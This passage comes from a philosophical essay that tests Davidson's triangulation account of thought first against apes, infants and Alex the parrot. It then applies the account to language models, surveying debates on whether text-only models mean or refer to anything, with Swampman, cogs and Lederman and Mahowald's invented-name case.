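A year later, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues published *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watching short films. In one film, a person in an ape costume hides in one of two haystacks while a man watches. The man leaves, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then runs off, and the man comes back to search. Of 30 apes that looked towards either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first at the one where he would wrongly expect to find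 the costumed figure. In a second film, with a stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man would wrongly expect to find the stone. Guessing would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about one time in sixty.

The apes might have been using a simple rule, that people search where they last saw a thing. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) tested this by first letting some apes handle an opaque barrier and others handle one that looked opaque from a distance but was see-through up close. All of them then watched a film in which a man was behind such a barrier when someone moved an object. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier expected him to search in the old place. They seem to have used their own experience to work out what he could see, which they could not have done with a rule about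 the visible events in the film.

This is the strongest evidence that a creature without language can take account of error, but the error is someone else's. Davidson requires the thinker to grasp that it may itself be wrong, and an ape can expect a man to go to the wrong haystack without having any view about its own beliefs. Verheggen would add that the ape only predicts what the man will do, and has had no exchange with him in which they disagreed about where something is.

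### Looking at things together

Before children can say much, they engage in joint attention that is close to what Davidson described. Christensen (2025), in *Situated psychology as triangulated*, compares Davidson's triangle with the work of the psychologist Michael Tomasello. Young infants mostly ignore people while handling objects, and ignore objects while engaged with people. At around nine months they begin to look where adults are looking, use adults' reactions as a guide, and play with an object and a person at the same time. Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello (1998) followed 24 infants through this change, from nine to fifteen months of age.

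Apes share attention less than humans do. Tomasello and Carpenter (2005) gave three young chimpanzees, raised mostly by humans, a series of ten studies designed for infants. The chimpanzees resembled the infants in many ways, but they never tried to share attention, either by looking back and forth between an object and a person or by pointing something out just to show it. Three animals are too few to settle what a species can do, and in 2022 Wilson, Slocombe and colleagues described a single incident in which a wild chimpanzee in Uganda did what those three had not. She held out a leaf she had been grooming until her mother looked at it, apparently wanting nothing else.

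Dorit Bar-On and Matthew Priselac argue in *Triangulation and the Beasts* (2011) that Davidson overlooked a kind of triangulation that lies between his primitive and linguistic kinds. They point to expressive behaviour. A dog that growls at a stranger shows how it feels and, by the direction of its gaze and body, what the feeling is about. Another dog can take in both and respond to the stranger, the growl or the growling dog's state. This is richer than two fish turning together, because each animal shows the other its attitude to the object. It also gives Davidson a way to describe a stage between mere reaction and judgment, which he said he lacked.

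Roskies has a related objection. She thinks triangulation does not require speech in particular, and that acting together could teach a creature that the world is independent of it. Davidson's defenders can reply to both objections that two dogs may respond differently to a stranger, and one may change its response after sniffing him, but neither can tell the other that the stranger is harmless. There is therefore no claim for the stranger's behaviour to prove right or wrong. Bar-On and Priselac have shown that animals interact in richer ways than Davidson allowed, but not that these interactions include disagreement.

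### A parrot that learned from conversation

Alex, an African grey parrot, learned English words by watching two people talk. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg would hold up an object that Alex wanted and ask an assistant what it was. She praised the assistant and handed over the object if the answer was right, and scolded the assistant and hid the object if it was wrong. They then swapped roles so Alex could see that either person might ask or answer, and he gradually joined in. Alex heard words used for objects that all three of them could see, and watched people use those words correctly and incorrectly.

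Alex learned to name about 50 objects, seven colours and five shapes. He could also answer different questions about a single object, giving the colour, shape or material of a green wooden triangle. In a study published in 1987, Pepperberg showed him pairs of objects and asked what was the same or different about them. He was right about 77 per cent of the time with familiar objects and 85 per cent with combinations that were new to him. Guessing would have been right about a third of the time. This bears on the aspect problem because Alex's answers separated features of the same piece of wood.

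Live people seem to have mattered. When Pepperberg tried to teach two younger parrots from audio recordings and videotapes, they did not learn to use the words, but they did learn from live tutors. Alex is the closest case in the animal literature to a system shaped by human conversation, but he was in the room with people who answered him, and the object was in view.

Davidson's mouse example does not cover Alex, who did much more than produce a sound on cue. But most of Pepperberg's tests scored him against an answer the trainer already had, and he could have learned which answers pleased her. One exchange is harder to explain that way. Alex was looking at coloured blocks in groups of two, three and six. When the experimenter asked him what colour the three were, he kept answering "five". When the experimenter finally asked what colour the five were, he said "none", which was correct. He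 had learned "none" for a different purpose, to say that two objects had nothing in common or did not differ. This suggests that he was attending to what was on the tray. It does not show that he could keep to an answer when a trainer disagreed, and give it up only because he saw from the tray that it was wrong.

### How animals fare on the four conditions

Many animals meet the condition of common causes, and Davidson never doubted this. Social animals, such as the monkeys and lionesses in Davidson's examples, also meet the condition of mutual response. But the evidence on joint attention shows that they meet it to very different extents. Human infants engage in joint attention by the age of one, while chimpanzees do so rarely, if at all.

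Animals without language fail the condition that disagreement be settled by the object, because the disagreement has to be in language. This failure is evidence that they lack thoughts only if Davidson was right that thought requires language. Alex the parrot is a partial exception, since he had words and used them for things his trainers could also see, but nobody has shown that he used them to disagree.

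Whether any animal understands that it can be wrong remains in dispute. Apes anticipate other people's mistakes, and a monkey that finds lettuce where it had seen a banana looks for the banana. These results neither show nor rule out that an animal can judge that it was wrong. If an ape could grasp its own errors, it would meet this condition without meeting the one about disagreement, and Davidson's claim that only communication can teach a creature that it may be wrong would be false.

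## The case that language models fail: Davidson on computers

A chatbot can talk about almost anything and can contradict the person it is talking to. No one has shown that Alex the parrot could do either. Davidson discussed machines that converse in two 1990 essays, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", both in *Problems of Rationality*. The computers he knew stored timetables and played chess, and he did not think they had thoughts. He saw no reason in principle why a computer could not have them, but he set conditions that a text-only model seems not to meet.

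### A conversation through a screen

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator types questions to two hidden respondents, a person and a computer, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator in a five-minute conversation. Davidson thought this prediction was probably right, because anyone can find out so little in five minutes. Computers took longer than Turing expected, but Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

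Davidson did not much care who won Turing's test, because a machine could fool people with tricks, and a machine that really thought might be easy to tell from a person. Even a pebble wired to give no answer might do well if the interrogator took it for an especially truculent human being. So Davidson dropped the second respondent in his Modified Test, where the interrogator questions one hidden object and has to decide whether it thinks. Anyone typing to a text-only model is in the same position as this interrogator.

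Suppose the object replies in good English, with answers that fit the questions and show apparent knowledge of the world. Davidson thought that such answers could not be accidental and must come from knowledge of English and of the world, so the interrogator can conclude that there is thought behind them. But the object may not be the one thinking. Someone could be reading the questions and typing the replies, though we can rule that out by telling the interrogator, truthfully, that the machine works on its own. Or a programmer who knew what dogs are could have settled what "dog" stands for, and then given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The machine's sentences would then have a meaning, like the recorded announcement about the Leeds train, but the machine would not mean anything by them.

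So far, this is an argument about evidence. The screen hides whatever connects the object's words with things, so the interrogator cannot tell what the object means, and therefore cannot tell whether it thinks. The American philosopher John Searle had already objected to the test on other grounds. He imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book and understands none of it, and he concluded that a machine needs the causal powers of a brain to understand anything. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* ("Language, Thought and Turing"), compares the two objections. Davidson accepted judging a machine from the outside, but he thought Turing let the interrogator observe too little. He said that if a friend of his turned out to be made of silicon, he would go on regarding the friend as a person.

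### Bringing the machine into the open

The interrogator needs to see how the machine's words depend on things he can also see. If it says "squirrel" when a squirrel runs along the fence, and does not say it when the fence is empty, he has begun to find out what the word means for it. Davidson described this as a three-way interaction among the machine, the interrogator and a shared world, which is triangulation with a machine as one of the participants. The machine's body therefore matters. The machine does not need to have our senses, since blind people perceive the same things as sighted people by other means, but it must respond to many of the things we notice, and we must be able to find out that it does.

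Nobody can bring a text-only model into the open in this way, because it has no other dealings with the world to observe. If I type "There's a squirrel on the fence", the model may reply with something sensible about squirrels, and it would do the same if I had made the squirrel up. A friend on the telephone would be fooled too, but she has seen squirrels on other days, and I could go to her house and watch her notice one. The objection to the model is that it has never had anything to do with a squirrel except through words, not that it cannot see the fence now.

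### Dogs and cogs

Suppose the machine has a camera and says "That's a dog" when someone asks and there is a dog in range. The interrogator tries many other words and finds that it uses all of them as he does. Davidson thought even this was not enough. When a person calls dogs "dogs", we assume she learned to do so by encountering dogs, and we are almost always right. A computer could have the same disposition because someone installed a program and a sensor that morning.

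Davidson explained why the difference matters with an argument he credited to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. The argument involves imaginary creatures called cogs, which seem exactly like dogs but are not dogs. A man has spent his life among cogs, which he calls "dogs", and has never seen or heard of a dog. One day he meets a terrier and says "That's a dog". Everyone present would agree with him, but he is mistaken in his own sense of the word, which applies to cogs. He means something different from us by "dog", even though he is disposed to say just what we would say.

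The man at least means *cog*, since he has had dealings with cogs. Davidson's computer has had dealings with neither animal. Davidson concluded that it cannot mean *dog* by "dog", and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all. By this point he was claiming that the machine lacks something it would need in order to mean anything, and was no longer discussing what an interrogator can find out.

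We can adapt the example to a text-only model by imagining a planet that has cogs instead of dogs, where people happen to have written exactly the same texts as we have. A model trained there could end up with exactly the same weights as one trained here. Nothing inside either model would make its word "dog" be about one animal rather than the other. If there is a difference, it comes from the writers, because ours had dogs in front of them and theirs had cogs. Davidson would say that only the writers mean anything. But a defender of inherited meaning can accept all of this and say that each model's word is about the animal its writers knew. The example shows that meaning depends on history, but not that the history has to be the speaker's own.

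### Swampman and the need for a history

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asked how much one could take away from a person and still have something that thinks. He thought it makes no difference whether the thing was born or built, or what it is made of. He was willing to consider even reconstituted orange juice, if it worked the same way as the material we are made of. Size and shape, in his view, matter only if they get in the way of communicating. But he did require a history, writing that a creature cannot have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples".

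In this essay he used Swampman, the replica of himself made by lightning, to separate a thing's origin from its history. He objected to the replica's lack of past interaction with the world, not to its origin in a swamp. It seems to recognise Davidson's friends, but it cannot remember them because it has never met them. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, says much the same of an accidental duplicate of a language model. If Swampman lacks only a history, it could presumably acquire one by spending enough time among people and things. Davidson said something similar about computers. If an artefact has a mind, we can come to understand it, but this takes longer than with a person because we have to observe some of its history rather than assume it.

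A trained language model, unlike Swampman, did not get its abilities by accident. It got them through training, and we know in outline how. A text-only model learned from an enormous amount of writing and then from feedback on its answers. Davidson's interrogator, by contrast, has no idea how the computer came to answer as it does. The dispute is over whether a history like the model's is enough for thought.

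Davidson's wording offers some support to both sides. His "somehow" is permissive, and a model's use of "dog" does trace back to dogs, through people who saw dogs and wrote about them. A few lines later, however, he says that an artefact must have "learned from causal interactions with the world", which sounds much stricter. In "Turing's Test" he had also considered a chain that runs through other people. Somebody's knowledge of dogs must have played a part in making the machine with the camera, but Davidson remarked that this part "may not justify" saying that the machine knows anything about dogs. That hedged remark is the closest he came to the case of a language model. He also admitted that it is unclear exactly what kind of history thinking requires, and he left open whether writing can carry causal contact with the things it describes.

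### After the chatbots arrived

Akoğlan, who teaches philosophy in Ankara, applied Davidson's objection to the models behind ChatGPT. She writes that they learn only from language, and so lack the experience of the outside world that using a language requires. She argues that we cannot find out whether they think, and says expressly that she is not concluding that they don't. Even if a model passed the Turing test to everyone's satisfaction, the question would remain open until people and models could be observed together in a shared world. She suggests that a robot might make this possible, or perhaps a model that takes in images and other input as well as text.

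This fits what Davidson said about the hidden object, but it leaves out the lesson of the cogs. It is also hard to stay agnostic about a text-only model for her reason, because we already know that it deals with squirrels and fences only through text. If that is enough for it to mean something by "squirrel", the lack of a shared view is no obstacle. If not, the model fails, and observing it further won't help.

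Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had taken a firmer view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He imagined that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot and gets the same answer. Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there or argue the point with Alice. People can consult the world to settle their disagreements and so, as Shanahan put it, "triangulate" on objective reality. The language model inside the chatbot has nothing outside itself to check its words against. Shanahan therefore concluded that the chatbot did not, properly speaking, have beliefs, even though it would be natural for Alice to say that both it and Bob knew the answer.

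Shanahan borrowed Davidson's word but said in a note that he was making a different point. Davidson had asked whether there could be belief without language, whereas Shanahan wanted to know when a machine's sentence reflects a belief. He did not think that adding a camera or a body would automatically be enough. A model that calls a photograph a picture of a dog might be responding to the kennel in it. He also pointed out that even in a robot that could find a sponge and clear up a spill, the language model had learned from text alone, without ever talking to anyone in a world they shared.

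Many readers took Shanahan to be saying that a language model is just a next-token predictor and so could never believe anything. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejected that reading and regretted some of his earlier sentences. He had meant to write about how we should use the word "belief", in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work. He suggested that we learn the word in situations where, for example, I ask whether the pot over there is full of water, and you walk over, look in and tell me. A simple chatbot cannot do this, but as systems are given images, tools and bodies, they get closer, and we need to be less and less careful about saying that they believe things.

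Many systems in use in 2026 already do something similar with files. If a user asks whether a folder is empty, the system looks and reports what it finds. On Shanahan's later view, this makes it more natural to say that such a system believes the folder is empty than to say so of the chatbot he described in 2022. Davidson would probably have wanted to know more, because someone could switch on a robot this morning and send it to look into the pot, and it would do everything the scene requires with almost no history.

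Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models' sentences have no meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. This goes further than Davidson, who allowed that a machine's sentences could have the meaning a programmer had given them. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intentions determine whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions. They also deny that a model can borrow its meanings from other speakers. Following Saul Kripke, they hold that a borrower must intend to use a name as the person she got it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to her pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

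Part of their case against intentions rests on a mistake about how the models work. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same string of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true only at the start, because each layer of the network then adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding words, as Millière and Buckner explain. This removes one reason for saying that a model can't intend anything, though it doesn't show that it does.

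### A machine without a programmer

Language models did not get their abilities in the way Davidson imagined. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* ("Structure, Intentions and Speech Automatisms"), points out that they do not run on linguistic rules written by a programmer. No engineer connected the word "dog" with dogs. A language model has learned most of what it can do, which counts somewhat in its favour, because Davidson said that an artefact must be able to learn and must have learned a great deal.

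Davidson's defenders can give the writers of the training text the programmer's role in his argument. Millions of those writers knew about dogs, and their knowledge explains why the model's sentences about dogs make sense. As Davidson said, there is thought behind the words, but it could all belong to the writers.

However, this explanation is less complete than the original one. The programmer was a single person who understood every word he gave the machine. No one has understood everything a language model was given, and the model often produces sentences that appear nowhere in its training text. It can combine what a vet wrote about dogs with what a lawyer wrote about leases and correctly answer a question that neither of them had considered. We can say whose knowledge went into that answer, but we can't find a person who had the thought it expresses. This does not prove that the model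 had the thought, since a pocket calculator also gives correct answers to sums that nobody has done before, but it does mean that we can't explain the answer just by saying that someone else did the thinking.

Davidson also said that it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child. Perhaps, then, a text-only model thinks a little. But he thought that a creature's thought would be limited by differences from us in what it can perceive, how it moves and how it shows its feelings. A small child already shares a good deal with us in all of these respects, while a text-only model shares nothing. The model can, however, explain and connect far more of its sentences than the child can. Davidson cared about both the similarities and this ability, but he did not say how much of one might make up for a lack of the other.

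### The brain in the vat

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees with Davidson that a machine does not count as thinking merely because it gives the right answers. He also agrees that some concepts depend on causal connections, so a machine with no causal link to Plato cannot think about Plato, and when it says "Plato" it is "shooting a blank". But he denies that this means the machine cannot think at all.

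Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat that is exactly like yours and receives the same nerve signals, but from different causes. It has no thoughts about Plato or water, but it can dream and is as good at mathematics as you are. Kuczynski argues that it even has the concept of a leg, since a leg is defined by what it does for an animal, and you can know this without ever having encountered a leg. So it can think that there is a four-legged creature moving about, without thinking of any particular creature. In his view, a brain cut off from the world loses some of its concepts but none of its intelligence, since a copy of Einstein's brain in a vat would surely not be stupid.

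Kuczynski also uses dreams about unicorns and goblins, but these are not much of a problem for Davidson, because the dreamer has spent her waking life among legs and faces. The brain in the vat is a better case because it has no such past. Davidson's best reply is that we can't define a leg by what it does for an animal unless we already have concepts such as *animal*, *stand* and *move*. Those concepts must also get their content from somewhere, and defining them by other concepts only raises the same question about the others. Kuczynski thinks that the brain has these concepts because it is just like ours. But Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's, and Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. Someone who finds that verdict absurd will side with Kuczynski, but finding it absurd does not show that Davidson drew the wrong conclusion from externalism. Davidson also only has to hold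 that nobody can have concepts without some causal connections, not that concepts *consist in* them, which is the view Kuczynski blames for the supposed error.

Kuczynski's second defence is that if the brain in the vat turns out to grasp no propositions, then intelligence must be something other than the ability to see how propositions bear on each other. Davidson could agree. He admired what the fly can do but didn't think it had beliefs. His claim was about propositional thought, which a language model could lack even if it were extremely intelligent in some other sense.

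Mathematics is a more serious difficulty. Nobody interacts causally with the number seven as we do with dogs, and Davidson's claim that a brain needs a history concerns ordinary thoughts about ordinary objects. Shanahan made a related point about logic in 2022. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever the words mean. So a model's lack of contact with the world is no reason to deny that it reasons. According to Millière and Buckner, leading models match or exceed human performance on some tests of advanced mathematics. Davidson would need a different argument to deny that such a model has mathematical beliefs, and he had one in his claim that nobody can have just one belief.

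### The flight to London

Suppose an Alitalia flight leaves Turin for London every Tuesday at 8:30 in the morning. Anyone can find this out from a computer, but Davidson denied that the computer knows it, because it has no information about what flights are, where Turin is, or even that Tuesday is a day. Similarly, he argued that to want to win at chess, a machine would have to understand what winning is in general and have other desires that could compete with this one. Until a system contains much of the basic information that people have, he thought, we can say that it represents facts, but not that it knows them. He thought that someone could, in principle, add all the missing information.

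In 1990 this was a good reason to deny that any existing computer had beliefs. As Davidson stated it, the argument fails against current models, because a text-only model has the surrounding information, whatever else it lacks. It can explain what a flight is, place Turin in northern Italy, work out that someone who turns up on Wednesday will have to wait six days, and point out that Alitalia stopped flying in 2021.

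One could reply that beliefs also have to fit together. In Davidson's example, if we are sure someone believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti, we should be reluctant to interpret anything she says as showing that she also believes the reverse. He thought that a creature that often violated such simple connections would have no beliefs. Millière and Buckner report that language models' success is often brittle, so that a superficial change in a task's wording can make their performance collapse. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that a model picks its words partly at random and can therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question. But people contradict themselves too, and Davidson asked only that a thinker be largely rational. How far a model falls short of this has to be measured, and the answer will differ between models.

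Some philosophers look for beliefs inside the model instead. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act. Davidson would have been more interested in the dispositions. He thought someone could know a computer's program completely without knowing what, if anything, the computer was thinking. He thought we would have to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's to find out.

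Davidson's defenders can also say that the information computers have gained since 1990 is more of the same. A language model explains "flight" in terms of aircraft and "aircraft" in terms of wings, but if none of these words is connected to anything in the world, the model has only the equivalent of a much longer timetable. That may be right, but it changes the argument. Davidson could originally object that the computer knew too little else to know when the plane left, even if it had a camera and a long past. The objection now is that the model has never had any contact with an aeroplane, which matters only if a thinker needs a history of its own with at least some of the things it talks about.

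## The case that human text supplies the social setting

A text-only model has never had any contact with an aeroplane, but it learned from the writing of people who had built aeroplanes, flown in them and argued about why one had crashed. Someone who accepts Davidson's requirement could say that these people have already done the triangulating, and that the model inherits the results. The argument has four steps:

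1. Human words got their meanings through triangulation among people who shared a world.
2. Training shapes a model's use of those words by the record of how people have used them.
3. So the words in the model's outputs carry the meanings that people gave them.
4. So the model has a place in the human practice of using those words.

The first step comes from Davidson. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), defends the second and third for names and words for kinds of things. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend them for whole sentences. They need only assume that people's words have meanings, however they got them. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), goes on to the fourth step. Samuel Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, connects the argument with Davidson's triangle.

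### Names passed from speaker to speaker

In Saul Kripke's picture, a name passes along a chain of speakers, and its reference depends little on their beliefs about the thing named. A man whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein, and so has a false belief about him. But he must intend to use the name as earlier speakers did.

Koch argues that a language model doesn't need this intention because it is "built to pick up and henceforth apply words in just the same way" as the texts it learned from. On this view, a model's "Einstein" refers to Einstein much as the man's does, although the model intends nothing. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects that relying on Kripke makes the case needlessly controversial, and instead offers an account inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch defended the Kripkean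 account in a reply, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025).

### Wheeler's triangle

Wheeler agrees with Koch that a model's sentences can be true or false, but denies that the model joins Kripke's chains. He says a model never takes in an internet post as a sentence with a meaning, only as data about which words are likely to follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books. Kant and A. J. Ayer meant something by their sentences, but that doesn't affect the count.

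This comparison is not very convincing. Anyone can count the "and"s in a book without attending to what it is about, but a system that has to predict how a sentence about Einstein continues will do better if it picks up on what people say about Einstein. Lederman and Mahowald observe that it does not matter which features of the ink a photocopier responds to, as long as it reliably turns words into words. Grindrod cites experiments on the model BERT in which researchers could tell from its internal states which expressions in a text referred to the same thing, although nobody had marked this in the training data. Wheeler himself says that a trained model has "implicitly internalized a semantics, a conception of the world, and inference", and if that is right, his view is closer to Koch's than he thinks.

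Wheeler's own account depends on what the designers built the model to do. Suppose he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and the bank's computer sends a "Message for SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name still refers to only one of them, because the bank and its customers share an arrangement for sending messages to particular people. Similarly, a thermostat that correctly displays 70.3°F displays a truth, though it has no intentions. Wheeler borrows the idea of a proper function, which is roughly what a thing is for, from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan. ChatGPT's designers made it to produce true sentences relevant to people's questions. Wheeler thinks they succeeded, and that this is why its sentences have truth-values.

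On Davidson's triangulation view, people's words can mean something and be true because a speaker and an interpreter can both point to things in the world they share. A language model cannot point to anything, but Wheeler holds that the interpreter's corner of the triangle emerges statistically from training on posts, and that the model also achieves a "virtual shared world".

Wheeler says this in only a few sentences, but the example of the child in the yard illustrates it. The adult was the child's interpreter. He understood and answered her when she said "dog", and could object if she called a fox a dog. A model has had no such interpreter, but its training text records how millions of adults use and understand the word, so the model can use "dog" in ways they would accept.

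However, a record of interpreters cannot do everything an interpreter does. The adult responded to the child's own word and to the animal in front of them both. The nearest thing in pretraining is the adjustment after a wrong prediction, which corrects the model only towards what somebody once wrote. If the writer had mistaken a fox for a dog, the algorithm would push the model towards "dog". The adult and the child in the yard could walk over and look at the animal, and either might have turned out to be wrong.

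Wheeler's phrase also leaves it unclear whether the virtual world is ours or a substitute for it. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson argues that it has to be ours, replying to M. Beatrice Fazi, who thinks that a language model builds a self-contained world of its own. Davidson argued that we could have no reason to call something a language if we could not translate any of it. We understand most of what a model produces, and we can pick out its mistakes only because the rest makes sense to us as talk about familiar things. Denson concludes that the model's sentences are, on the whole, about the world we live in. The beliefs of the people who wrote the training text connect the model's sentences to that world, but only in the aggregate, because the processing breaks any link between one writer's belief and one sentence of output. Denson does not credit the model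 with beliefs of its own.

### An accidental copy of a model

Wheeler adapts Davidson's Swampman to test what a model's history contributes. He imagines that an exact duplicate of a language model comes into existence by accident, without anyone having designed it or trained it on human writing. It would give the same answers as the original, but Wheeler denies that it would be telling anyone truths. Its sentences would be like words a wave happened to leave in the sand.

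If Wheeler is right, what a model's words mean depends on its past as well as its present structure. But the duplicate lacks both a training history and designers with a purpose, so the example cannot show which of them matters. Wheeler thinks both do. He agrees with Koch that the outputs would have no meaning if people had not meant something by the training text, but adds that the designers' intentions must connect the model with that text.

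A case from Lederman and Mahowald separates the role of the designers' purpose from that of the human text. Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, for use in other software. Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. If the designers' purpose gave the outputs their meaning, only Team B's model would produce meaningful text, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. Wheeler could accept this result, because he already allows that two identical systems can differ in this way. But both models learned the word "Shakespeare" from the same people writing about the same poet, and that seems enough to explain why the word refers to him in both. The designers' purpose instead explains why it makes sense to treat the chatbot's output as an answer to a question.

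### A library that invents names

Lederman and Mahowald use the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are like libraries, which contain a great deal of knowledge but don't know anything. On this view, models pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so any meaning in their outputs must be derivative, like the meaning of a photocopy. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the name "Shakespeare" on each copy still refers to the poet.

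Language models pose a difficulty for this case because they produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald start with a much simpler program, which picks single words at random from its training text. Each time it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, because the program has in effect copied it from someone who was writing about him. They judge that if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only chance put the words together.

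A language model's sentences can nearly always be understood according to the conventions of English because the text it was trained on could be too. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a new sentence inherits its meaning in two ways: each word gets its meaning from earlier uses, and the words form a meaningful whole because the model has learned from the text how to combine them. A false sentence, such as "Plato was born in 1564", still has a meaning.

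Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for them and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had called him that before, so it cannot have inherited its reference from the training text.

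Some other person's intentions might supply the reference. Lederman and Mahowald have already ruled out the designers' purposes with the case of the two teams. They do not think feedback from human raters can explain the reference either, since models trained without that feedback also produce text that seems meaningful. The user who typed the request might supply it, but a program that generates prompts at random could send the model the same request, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. The reader might also supply it. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak something that sounds like "rain", only on nights before rain. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frog, but the croak would not be an English word. A theory on which the reader's understanding is enough therefore has to explain why the model's words have a meaning and the frog's croak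 does not.

Lederman and Mahowald's preferred solution is that the model itself may have intentions. They appeal to interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. A good explanation of this kind makes accurate, easily derived predictions in many circumstances. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can expect it to say that Lu teaches students and reads French. This is much easier to predict by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor than by calculating with its weights. Lederman and Mahowald think that invented names provide some evidence for such attitudes, though they also have some sympathy for the view that the names don't refer to anything.

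A hospital's computer can also give a new patient a number that nobody has used before, and the number refers to that patient. But the hospital's programmers wrote the rule that links numbers to patients, so the example doesn't show that a system can introduce a name without intending anything. Nobody wrote a rule that links "Marion Starlight" to Robespierre, so the problem is real. The solution proposed by Lederman and Mahowald credits the model with a mind because of how the model behaves. It no longer depends on inheritance, since a system with a quite different history could behave in the same way. Lederman and Mahowald count Davidson among the interpretationists, but on Verheggen's reading he would not accept their solution as it stands, because she holds that nobody can interpret a speaker without triangulating with them.

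### Using words without meeting what they name

Grindrod argues that a language model can have a place in human linguistic practice, but he does not claim that it has a mind. He doubts that pretraining alone could give a model mental states that are about anything. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words stood for nothing would probably still learn to predict that language well. But he thinks the model's sentences can be meaningful, because a sentence can be about something by belonging to a language that people already use. Producing such a sentence requires less than having a thought does.

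Grindrod first develops the idea using the British philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Aristotle's friends were producers of the name "Aristotle". They could recognise him and add to what people knew about him. Everyone alive today is only a consumer and depends on information that others have passed down, but we still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers too. As evidence that they have the relevant information, he cites studies of how well pretrained models can label the names in a text, such as by marking "Barbara" as a person and "the NHS" as an organisation.

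Evans also required a consumer to intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod considers a version of Evans's theory that drops this requirement, and he finds another theory without it in Millikan's work. According to Millikan, people go on using a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and a new use of the word has its meaning because it descends from those earlier uses. An ant that happens to trace the word "Nero" in the sand has not used it, because the word's history had nothing to do with the ant's path. That history does help explain why a language model produces the word, since the model learned when and where people use it. Grindrod admits that words like "that" are more difficult, because what they refer to often depends on pointing, tone of voice or what the speakers can see.

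Evans's distinction makes the fourth step plausible, but it also shows how unusual a model's role in the practice would be. A woman who is a consumer of "Aristotle" is a producer of many other names, such as those of her sister and her street. She therefore meets Verheggen's condition that triangulation must have fixed the meanings of at least some of a speaker's words. A text-only model is a consumer of every name it has taken from people. Grindrod accepts this and describes models as parasitic on human speakers, but does not show that they meet Verheggen's condition.

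### Deferring without intending to

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the third step. They discuss Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved. When Lucy repeats the web page's claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Some philosophers conclude that picking up a word from people who use it with a certain meaning is enough to use it with that meaning, a view Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "weak deference". They reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name as it is used on the web page.

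On their account, Lucy acquired a concept of Peano from the page, and this concept explains why she says "Peano" when she does. She does not have to think about her intention or be able to put it into words. If she named her pet Peano, she would need a second concept to explain her use of the pet's name. They argue that a language model has nothing comparable, partly because it encodes a name the same way no matter whom it belongs to. If most uses of "Muhammad" in its training text referred to a famous boxer, on a purely causal theory the model would be referring to the boxer even when it told another Muhammad his credit score.

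As with "bat", however, the encoding is the same only until the network takes account of the surrounding words. If a user says that her aardvark is called Peano, a model can go on to discuss both the aardvark and the mathematician without confusing them. The states that make this possible come from different texts and explain different uses of the name, which is much of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of Lucy's two concepts. They could answer that Lucy's concepts also figure in her beliefs, and that a model has no beliefs. But then they must show that the model has no mind before they can conclude that its outputs are meaningless. A defender of inherited meaning can grant that the model has no mind and still keep the third step.

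Lucy's case also helps decide between Koch and Wheeler. Wheeler thinks a model treats names as if they were detailed descriptions. If descriptions settled what its names referred to, a model trained only on pages like the one Lucy read would be referring to Gödel when it produced "Peano", because Gödel fits the description. On Koch's account, the model would be saying something false about Peano, just as Lucy does, which seems the better result.

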